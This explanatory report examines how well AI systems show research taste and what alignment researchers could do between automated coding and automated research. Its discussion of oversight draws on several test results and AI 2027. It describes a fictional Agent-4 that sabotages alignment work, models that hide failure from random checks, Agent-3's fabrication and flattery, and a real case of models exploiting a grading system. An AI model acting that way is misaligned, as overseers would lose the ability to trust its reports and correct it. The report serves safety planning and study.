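Part of Fable 5's shortfall came from a bias that models showed when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. They tended to prefer the proposal that answered it more directly, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about four of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

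Readers objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to think. For every 15 proposals, the researchers spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal. The models reasoned for at most a few thousand words and couldn't search the web. Another reader pointed out that only the researchers could discuss their judgments with a colleague. A fairer summary is that, on pairs where one proposal seemed clearly better, models agreed with researchers less than researchers agreed with one another after a short discussion.

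*TASTE* tests whether a model can judge if a safety project is worth doing, which most tests leave out. Nobody carried out the proposals, and models are scored against the judgments of ten researchers, so a model with better judgment would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. In Baig and colleagues' analysis of the researchers' discussions, 23 per cent of disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle many of these. Another 21 per cent arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

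### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

Early P-Zero Research results influenced the AI Futures Project in August 2026. They put Anthropic's Opus 5 about level with expert humans in research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), published in October, reports the full evaluation. The evaluation measures taste much as Lifland defines it, by how much a researcher gets out of a given amount of experiment compute.

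*TasteVal* separates taste from coding by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The process ends once the Researcher has used 40 hours on one H100, a chip common in AI training, or after five days. The eight tasks include selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the task details secret so that future models can't learn the answers.

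The study recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent and budget, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the best attempt reached in 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

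| Model | Compute multiplier | 95 per cent range | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.06 to 0.28 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 | 8 |
| Opus 5 | 1.12 | 0.64 to 1.85 | 4 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.68 | 0.76 to 3.81 | 7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.25 | 1.16 to 4.29 | 7 |

The result for Opus 5 fits the early report. Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole range lies above the human standard, and its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single multiplier, because results differ greatly from task to task.

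The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold if returns to compute diminish. Suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to an expert's score, which reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. Its compute multiplier is 2, because it matches the expert's 40-hour score in half the time, but its final result is only 10 per cent better. The compute multiplier matters more to a company that wants the same progress from fewer chips, while the quality of the final result matters more to one that wants a result nobody has achieved before.

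The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to chance. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

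Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality. Most used known methods, alone or in combination, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Of the experts' submissions, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe, 72 per cent combined published components and 8 per cent modified one, so the experts invented nothing either. Invention may not help within forty hours on one chip, in which case *TasteVal* can't show whether AI systems or experts would be better at it.

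The models also depended on having a score to aim for. In versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and they exaggerate the models' disadvantage because the experts used for comparison had seen the scores. Still, real research teams often have to invent their own measure of progress, and a bad one can waste months.

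In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main study. The best models had closed about half the gap between the error of a simple guess (that the score would stay the same as last time) and the lowest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90 per cent of that gap by October 2030. So models have improved much faster at choosing experiments than at predicting results, which suggests that they often succeed by reacting well to results they didn't foresee.

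Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model as an illustration. The model's estimated chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These results assume that taste in frontier research improves as fast as taste on their tasks, which take under ten minutes to score and need a single chip.

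### Ranking experiments before any results

In *TasteVal*, a model learns from each result before it chooses again. Kanke tested the choice a researcher makes before there are any results. Six models each read seven recent NLP papers and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. They estimated the chance that each experiment would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how much they were worth pursuing. Other agents then tried to run every experiment, regardless of rank.

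Three AI auditors and two AI judges of novelty found 194 of 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way other researchers were unlikely to think of. For one paper, the four larger models all began by checking the same argument in the same way, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The models were worse at choosing among the experiments they proposed than at proposing them. Their top choice was the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had listed first. Their forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five proposals.

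This is close to the decision a company faces when several teams want the same chips. But the study didn't compare the models with human researchers, who may also be bad at it. The models also knew that every experiment would run, so they had less reason to rank carefully. Two of the three auditors were among the six models tested, although they didn't know which model had made each proposal.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a test based on real sessions in which one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Anthropic asked various Claude models what they would have done at that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Newer models did better, but the test uses only moments when the human made a poor choice, so a model could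 beat the human at every one of them and still have worse research taste overall.

### Whole research projects

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is facing data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

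Both rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' work went wrong at particular points:

| Part of the project | Kind of work | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| First hypotheses | Selection | Proposed ideas similar to the human researchers' own early ones |
| Coding and running experiments | Implementation | Ran hundreds of experiments and repaired failing machines |
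| Choosing data | Selection | Relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Dropping ideas | Selection | Gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after weak tests |
| Interpreting failures | Selection | In one paper, took a few failed methods as evidence that no such method could work |
| Responding to criticism | Selection | Added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again |

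One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other had rejected all six of its approaches after 14 hours, with about 110 hours left, and spent the rest of its time on a paper about why they had failed. Both used less than half of their budget for model use. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes but spent its budget too quickly rather than too slowly.

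The agents overcame every technical problem except a bug in the software that ran them, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question before the study had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. The collaborators were more accurate about the research itself, giving a median 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

The agents could find many of the faults in their own work by asking other AI systems to review their drafts. These AI reviewers raised several of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but they listed serious faults beside trivial ones, and the agents gave every fault the same weight. It is also unclear how good the AI reviewers were, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both papers.

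Two projects are a small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study shows that the agents' work fell short of a good conference paper. No human tried to answer the same questions in six days, so the study does not measure how far the agents fell short of a person with the same time and money.

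### Whether coding is coming first

Opus 4.8 was nearly as efficient as the best expert on each task in *TasteVal*, but in Kirgis and colleagues' study it ran into dead ends and didn't recover. Opus 5 was about level with the experts in *TasteVal* but close to chance in *TASTE*. These differences have more to do with the tests than with the models. *TasteVal* provides a well-chosen problem and a reliable score after every experiment. Much of the judgment required in the other two tests is in working without these.

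The failed projects fit the predicted order of coding before taste well, because the agents could do the engineering but lacked research taste. *TasteVal* fits it less well, because Opus 5.5 beat strong experts at choosing experiments while Anthropic's research still depended on its staff. But an AI also wrote all the code in *TasteVal*. AI now seems to have both skills on small problems with a clear score, so the test can't show that taste came first.

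This roughly fits the argument from checkability, except that some parts of research taste are themselves easy to check. Anthropic likewise reports that its agents outperformed human researchers on a well-specified alignment problem. The parts of taste that are easy to score are improving quickly, and they are also the easiest to test. A good test of choosing research directions would require pursuing many directions for years, including those that researchers would normally reject. AI could therefore pass every convenient test of taste some time before it became a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

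If Clark is right that most progress comes from scaling up a system and fixing what breaks, much of frontier research may resemble *TasteVal*, and the gap between automated coding and a SAR could be short. Kirgis and colleagues' results are more relevant if progress depends on choosing the right problem and abandoning the wrong one. They write that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

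Slow tests also end up measuring older models. By the time *TasteVal* appeared, the best multiplier was nearly three times that of Opus 4.8, and nobody had yet published a repeat of the two research projects with Opus 5.5. AI companies see their newest models before anyone else does, so how they use them is also evidence. Kanke cites a 2026 METR assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, which found no sign that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

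## What alignment researchers would do between the two milestones

A company with a superhuman coder (SC) but no superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would still need people to choose questions, direct agents and judge results. Its alignment researchers would get much more done, especially in experimental work, and so would their colleagues trying to make AI more capable.

### OpenBrain's human staff

OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, has a superhuman coder (SC) from March 2027. By June, most of its human employees can no longer contribute anything useful. Some don't notice, and they hold their AI teams back by micromanaging them. The best AI researchers have stopped coding but still help, because OpenBrain has struggled to reproduce some of their research taste and planning ability in its models.

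Even these researchers often suggest experiments that the AI has already run. It replies at once with a report that it tested the idea three weeks ago and found it unpromising. The researchers work in shifts around the clock and spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AI has produced.

If OpenBrain removed its human researchers in June, research would slow by 50 per cent, so human judgment still doubles the company's pace. AI software progress is running ten times as fast as it would without AI, and with AI alone it would run about five times as fast. Most of the staff add nothing, so a small group of people accounts for the whole difference.

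OpenBrain's alignment team follows a plan much like that of OpenAI's Superalignment team. It uses existing methods to train Agent-3 to follow the company's written rules, tests whether the training worked, and then has Agent-3 develop better methods for the next model. The training partly succeeds, but the tests don't show whether Agent-3 has internalised the rules or will act differently once its circumstances change. OpenBrain has Agent-3 develop the new methods anyway.

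Agent-4, the SAR, is running by September, and people can barely follow the research. The alignment team's most important contribution comes at this point, and it involves almost no code. Three kinds of evidence have accumulated:

- Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage them.
- Probes that read its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover.
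- Experiments on deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods would probably not detect or remove such aims.

Each result has an innocent explanation, and the probes are known for false alarms. The researchers judge that the results are serious when taken together, write a memo, and ask the company to shelve Agent-4 until they know more. Interpreting ambiguous results is part of research taste, and in this story it is the last part that people do themselves.

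In the more hopeful of the story's two endings, the company slows down and has a few months to build a safer AI. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write an ending that turned out well even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but had trouble finding one that seemed realistic.

### The 2026 plan for a slower takeoff

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and it gives researchers much longer. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. It would also require companies to publish what happens in their largest training data centres, including their alignment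 techniques.

This changes how long people remain useful and how many can take part, but apparently not which skills they need. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter who seems to be one of its authors agrees that AI may not become good at philosophy by default, and that making it so may be very difficult. Under the plan, many people would have access to roughly human-level AI for many years and would, with luck, make progress on the problem. The commenter adds that the team should have thought about this more carefully.

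A supplement to the scenario, which its writers describe as a very rough draft, covers a harder case called Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its rivals by between one and twelve months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company would keep improving its AI until it could automate both AI research and continuing safety work. The company would then stop, spend most of its lead making that AI trustworthy, and hand the work over to it.

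The supplement's writers worry most about AI's ability to do open-ended conceptual research, in fields such as AI safety and philosophy, where good work is hard to tell from bad. If AI is comparatively poor at this, it could speed up capability research enormously before it can take over the safety work. The writers think that even if a company followed the plan, the most likely outcome is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

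### Which work speeds up

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, a note on his own team's strategy, Africa (2026) sorts alignment research into four kinds, a finer division than empirical versus conceptual. He bases it on five traits that make a research task easy to automate: easily checked results, a clear specification, fast feedback, plenty of training data and few fields to combine. These traits tend to occur together.

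| Kind of work | Example | What Africa expected in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Run a set of standard tests on a new model | Almost full automation within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | Steady improvement, with no sign of a limit |
| Making a vague concern precise | Define deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | Researchers perhaps twice as productive, with no sudden change within 18 months |
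| Strategic judgment | Decide which threats the field should study | Help at the margins; the last to be automated |

Africa thinks the third kind delays most of his team's research. In three of its five research agendas, the team states that it has not found the right precise questions. AI can suggest 20 possible definitions, but someone has to recognise the one that captures the original worry. He admits there is hardly any quantitative evidence about this skill. He also expects well-specified mathematical work to be automated 6 to 12 months later than experiments on models, so a theorist may stay essential for longer than an experimenter even when both have clear instructions.

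By Amdahl's law, an SC could speed up some alignment projects much more than others. An empirical project with the earlier example's mix of coding, experiments and discussion would go 3.8 times as fast, so six months of work would take about seven weeks. A conceptual project with 5 per cent coding and the rest reading, argument and writing would go 1.05 times as fast. It might go about twice as fast if Africa's guess of a twofold gain from AI as a sparring partner is right.

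Capability research involves much the same mix of work as empirical alignment research, so it would speed up too. Automated coding helps teams more when they need fewer chips, so capability research might speed up slightly less if, as Kokotajlo and Lifland suspected, researchers at leading companies depend on chips more than AI safety researchers do.

Each advance in capability changes what alignment researchers have to study. Suppose a team shows that a training method makes the current model honest, but the next model learns differently. The team has to rerun its tests and may have to redesign them. An SC makes the experiments quick, but people must still work out whether the old reasoning applies, and an SC helps little with that.

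### Minutes per week of engineering

An SC would give each researcher the equivalent of 900 top engineers to supervise, with 30 times as many agents as researchers and each agent 30 times as fast as the best engineer. By this report's own arithmetic, a researcher who spent an entire 40-hour week on review would have

2,400 minutes ÷ 900 ≈ 2.7 minutes

for each engineer-week of output. If the agents also worked through nights and weekends, it would be 38 seconds. Suppose that a careful review of one engineer-week takes four hours. She could then check 10 of the 900, or about 1 per cent.

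AI 2027 gives a similarly pessimistic account of review. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. OpenBrain uses the older Agent-2 to help, which makes the workload manageable but means that a less capable system is supervising a more capable one.

The calculation exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a company short of chips could not use 900 engineers' worth of code per researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected an SC to make research only about five times as fast. A researcher who used to interpret one finished experiment a week would then have five, with eight hours for each. That is enough time to think about what a result means, but not to read all the code that produced it. Eight hours may be too little for some of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024, who said they needed to know the code to understand the result.

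The weaker coding milestone, the automated coder (AC), would also leave reviewers more time to check each piece of work. Kokotajlo guessed that an AC would correspond to coding about 20 times as fast. If each researcher directs the equivalent of 20 engineers, she has two hours of a 40-hour week to review each engineer's weekly output. Reviewers might therefore keep up at first but fall behind as the company moves from an AC towards an SC.

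Other AI systems would have to do most of the reading, with people deciding what deserves a closer look. That decision also takes taste. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents lacked it and gave every fault on their AI reviewers' lists the same weight. A person with good taste could instead spend the week on the two that might overturn the conclusion.

The Plan C supplement makes the related argument that, beyond a certain point, smarter AI would not give the company more safety research it could use, because people would have to understand the work before letting the AI continue. On this view, money spent on clearer reports and better checking tools could be worth more than money spent on more agents.

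### Months for thinking

The difficulty with code review is its volume, while conceptual work is limited because people can't think much faster after the superhuman coder (SC) than before it. AI 2027 estimates the gap between the milestones at 0.3 years, or 3.6 months. In that time, software advances as far as people alone would have taken it in about 3.5 years, which is the median after including the 15 per cent chance of no gap. The comparison below is this report's own calculation.

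| Gap | Why it has this length | Time for unaided thinking | Software progress, in human-only time | Progress per month of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years | Published estimate | 3.6 months | 3.5 years | About 12 months |
| 2 years | AI speeds research up much less than expected | 24 months | 3.5 years | 1.75 months |
| 2 years | The SAR is much harder to build than expected | 24 months | 20 years | 10 months |

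Both long gaps last 24 months, but they would be very different to work in. In the first, software improves not quite twice as fast as it would with people alone, so a researcher who spends half a year on an argument would find the models fairly similar at the end. In the second, research runs at the published speed, and the gap is long only because much more progress is needed to reach the second milestone. In half a year, software would improve as much as it would in five years with people alone. Theorists would have time to develop ideas, but would have to keep checking whether they still described current systems.

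If AI help doubled researchers' output, the 3.6 months would be equivalent to about seven, and the 24 months to four years. Adding researchers would also help, but only up to a point, because they can work on different questions at the same time but each argument has to go through criticism and revision in order. If a new idea needs six months of criticism and revision before other researchers trust it, no idea started at the coding milestone will be ready within a 3.6-month gap, while a two-year gap would leave time for four such rounds.

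### Why empirical results are easier to judge

Carlsmith thinks AI could eventually do much of the conceptual work that we have so far assumed people must do themselves, but by an indirect route that begins with empirical work.

Carlsmith expects people to judge automated empirical work about as well as they judge normal science, though less easily than work with a measurable goal, such as making a program faster. Conceptual claims are harder to judge. If an agent claims that a certain definition of deception covers every case that matters, readers can only think about it and look for counterexamples, which he considers a comparatively weak form of evaluation.

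The indirect route is to have automated empirical researchers improve how people evaluate other alignment research. Some of this work would test ways of checking the research itself. For example, a team could take 200 sound conceptual arguments, plant a known error in half of them, and measure how often an AI critic finds the errors and how often it objects to the sound arguments. Agents could build and run hundreds of such tests. Other experiments would examine the AI that produced the research, for example to test whether its training had made it honest or merely agreeable. If people had good reason to trust that AI, they would need to rely less on their own ability to follow each argument.

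It is unclear how far this approach would generalize. Someone already understands each planted error, so a critic that finds 95 per cent of them may still miss a mistake that the whole field shares. Researchers also have to build the tests, improve the critics, and then check that the improvement holds on new kinds of argument before they can rely on the critics for new conceptual work. At seven weeks per empirical project, a team could finish two in a row during a 0.3-year gap and about fifteen during a two-year gap.

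Carlsmith names three conditions for automating alignment research safely. People must be able to evaluate the research, deal with AI that schemes to undermine it, and put in enough time, computing power and effort. A short gap between the two milestones makes the third condition much harder to meet.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong argued that capability research may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on alignment. A company can judge capability by measures such as its revenue from AI, while assessing alignment depends on human judgment that may be wrong. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, but a failure to align a very capable system may not be recoverable. The argument gives a reason to expect automated alignment research to fall behind during the gap, which agrees with the arithmetic above, but it does not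 show that such research would fail.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the conceptual work is necessary. According to Africa, Carlsmith thinks people could verify a case for a system's safety reasonably well from independent lines of evidence. If so, human judgment would be needed mainly to weigh many checkable results. Africa notes the suspicion that this works only if people can follow every argument needed to align superintelligence.

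### Convincing but wrong

The main objection to relying on automated researchers is that they could produce convincing but false results. Agents that lack research taste could do this even without bad intentions.

Suppose an agent trains a model to be honest, and its score on an honesty test rises from 70 to 95 per cent. The code is correct and the improvement is far larger than chance would produce. But the model has learned to recognise the test and is no more honest elsewhere. A good researcher would suspect this and try the model in situations that look nothing like a test. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, one agent similarly failed to consider other explanations when it took a few failed methods as evidence that no such method could work. On *TASTE*, the best model agreed with experienced safety researchers about which proposal was better only 60 per cent of the time.

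Agent-3 in AI 2027 also tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. It does so less often as the training goes on, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying. On well-defined machine-learning tasks, researchers can tell honest answers from dishonest ones and train it accordingly, so it passes the honesty tests. On philosophical questions, it tells people what they want to hear. It would therefore mislead alignment researchers more in conceptual work, where they are less able to notice, than in empirical work.

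Agent-3's many copies try to align Agent-4 but fail for much the same reasons as the human staff. They can't reliably tell success from failure, and those in charge are unwilling to give up enough performance for safety.

Agent-4 is worse, because its aims conflict with OpenBrain's. It holds back effort only on the small part of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose it. Random checks would rarely catch this. If 1 per cent of 900 engineer-weeks contained sabotage and a researcher examined 10 of them at random, she would have about a one in ten chance of even picking a bad one. She would do better to check the projects whose failure would most benefit a misaligned AI, if she could identify them.

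The scenario's account of Agent-3 and Agent-4 is speculation about systems that don't exist, but there is some real evidence for the milder fault. AI 2027 cites a report by OpenAI researchers that models in one of the company's leading training runs exploited the grading system to get higher scores, and that the researchers caught them partly because the models had written down what they were about to do.

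These objections apply more strongly to some of Carlsmith's proposals than to others. If another team can repeat an experiment on new models and new tests, they will probably catch a false result, even if the original write-up was persuasive. The objections are more serious for his indirect route, because the agents would be building the tests that people later use to decide which agents to trust. An error at that stage could make a lot of flawed later work look sound.

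### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic has tried out part of this work. In April, it asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models that already help to build their successors could help alignment researchers in a similar way. In a broader study in August, the company had Claude further train a model to reduce ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with prompts designed to get around a model's rules.

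Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that Claude found a fix for all ten alignment failures. Each fix improved the target benchmarks without making the model less capable. When Anthropic tested the best methods further, they also worked on alignment benchmarks Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had practised on. They worked on Petri too, an open-source tool that puts a model through long simulated conversations with someone trying to make it misbehave.

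On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. If the model had started at 60 out of 100, Claude's method would have raised its score to 94 and the human researchers' method would have raised it to 68.

The difference is much larger than their research taste alone could explain. Claude improved its methods through repeated testing, and these were compared with ideas from experienced researchers. An idea that someone has tested and revised many times will usually beat a first proposal. To find out who chooses experiments better, Anthropic would have to give people the same coding agents, chips and number of attempts as Claude, much as *TasteVal* did for capability tasks.

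The result may still be useful to alignment teams, because automated coding lets them test ideas repeatedly with little effort. A company that could get an 85 per cent improvement overnight would not care much whether it came from good taste or persistence. The checks on unseen benchmarks and larger models also partly address the worry about convincing but wrong results, since a method that only exploited the original benchmarks should have failed those checks.

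But people had already done the parts of the work that an SC would leave to them, which were naming the failures, finding ways to measure them and deciding what would count as success. In Carlsmith's terms, this was close to the easiest kind of alignment research, where the task is to improve a number. The study also can't show whether the methods would work on an AI that was deliberately deceiving its developers and knew how they tested for it.

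### Preparing for a short gap, a long gap or none

In his advice, Africa assumes that coding is automated well before judgment. He would stop hiring and funding people mainly to carry out specified tasks, and would build tools that let agents do that work. His own team would concentrate on strategy and on making problems precise. He would fund outside researchers to make problems precise and to do open-ended technical work. He also suggests, with low confidence, hiring many people with good taste.

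The plan depends on research taste not being substantially automated within 18 months of March 2026, or by September 2027. Some forecasts now put the SAR in 2027, so the advice could become outdated soon after people act on it. This matters more for some parts of the advice than for others, as a comparison of three possible gaps shows.

| | No gap | About four months | About two years |
|---|---|---|---|
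| What people do after the coding milestone | Decide whether to trust an AI that is already as good as the best researchers | Run and judge projects they have already planned | Develop new research programmes, including conceptual ones |
| What to prepare | Precise questions and standards of evidence | A ranked list of experiments, with tests and chips ready | People with good taste, tools and shared infrastructure |
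| What would come too late | Anything that needs coding agents first | New staff, new theories | Little, if work starts promptly |

With a four-month gap, researchers have time for about two empirical projects in a row, so they should choose both beforehand. They will also need computing power, and staff across the company will have more experiments than its chips can run. An alignment team that first requests computing power at the coding milestone may spend much of the gap waiting for it.

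A two-year gap would make slower investments worthwhile. A new researcher who starts a year before the coding milestone could learn from hundreds of experiments before her judgment is most needed. The company could work through Carlsmith's stages in order and discard evaluation methods that fail. Under the ten-year delay proposed in the AI Futures Project's scenario, even a student who has not yet chosen a field could contribute.

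If the first SC is already a SAR, there is no period when AI writes the code while people still supply the research taste. People would have to judge the new AI with whatever ideas they had made precise by then. The Plan C supplement suggests preparing a test of whether AI can do conceptual research. Researchers could keep some of their own results unpublished and see whether a model arrives at them independently, or train a model on a restricted set of texts and see whether it rediscovers known ideas. Both need planning years ahead, because a result can't serve as a test once it is in the training data.

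Some preparation makes sense however long the gap is. A coding-heavy project that takes six months today might take seven weeks after the coding milestone, while a conceptual project would take nearly as long as it does now. Other things equal, researchers should do the conceptual work first and leave the code for later. They should still run some experiments, because people acquire research taste largely that way, and researchers will be needed for their taste once coding is automated.

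Underestimating the gap between the milestones also does less harm than overestimating it. Researchers who prepare for a four-month gap and get two years have a list of experiments ready and can start early, but those who have just hired a group of beginners and get only four months can't speed up the beginners' education. This favours preparing for a short gap first, then adding slower investments where they don't take senior researchers away from the urgent work.

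Companies can also lengthen the gap on purpose, or pause after it. The Plan C supplement proposes pausing late, when AI can help most with safety research. This makes sense for empirical work, since a month with an SC might be worth nearly four months without one. The argument is weaker for conceptual work if people still have to do it unaided, because they get the same month of thinking whenever the pause comes, and an earlier pause gives them simpler systems to think about. The supplement doesn't expect companies to choose the moment well in any case. It predicts that they will probably increase capabilities too quickly, insist on keeping people involved for too long, and end up leaving the decisions to AI because people can no longer keep up.
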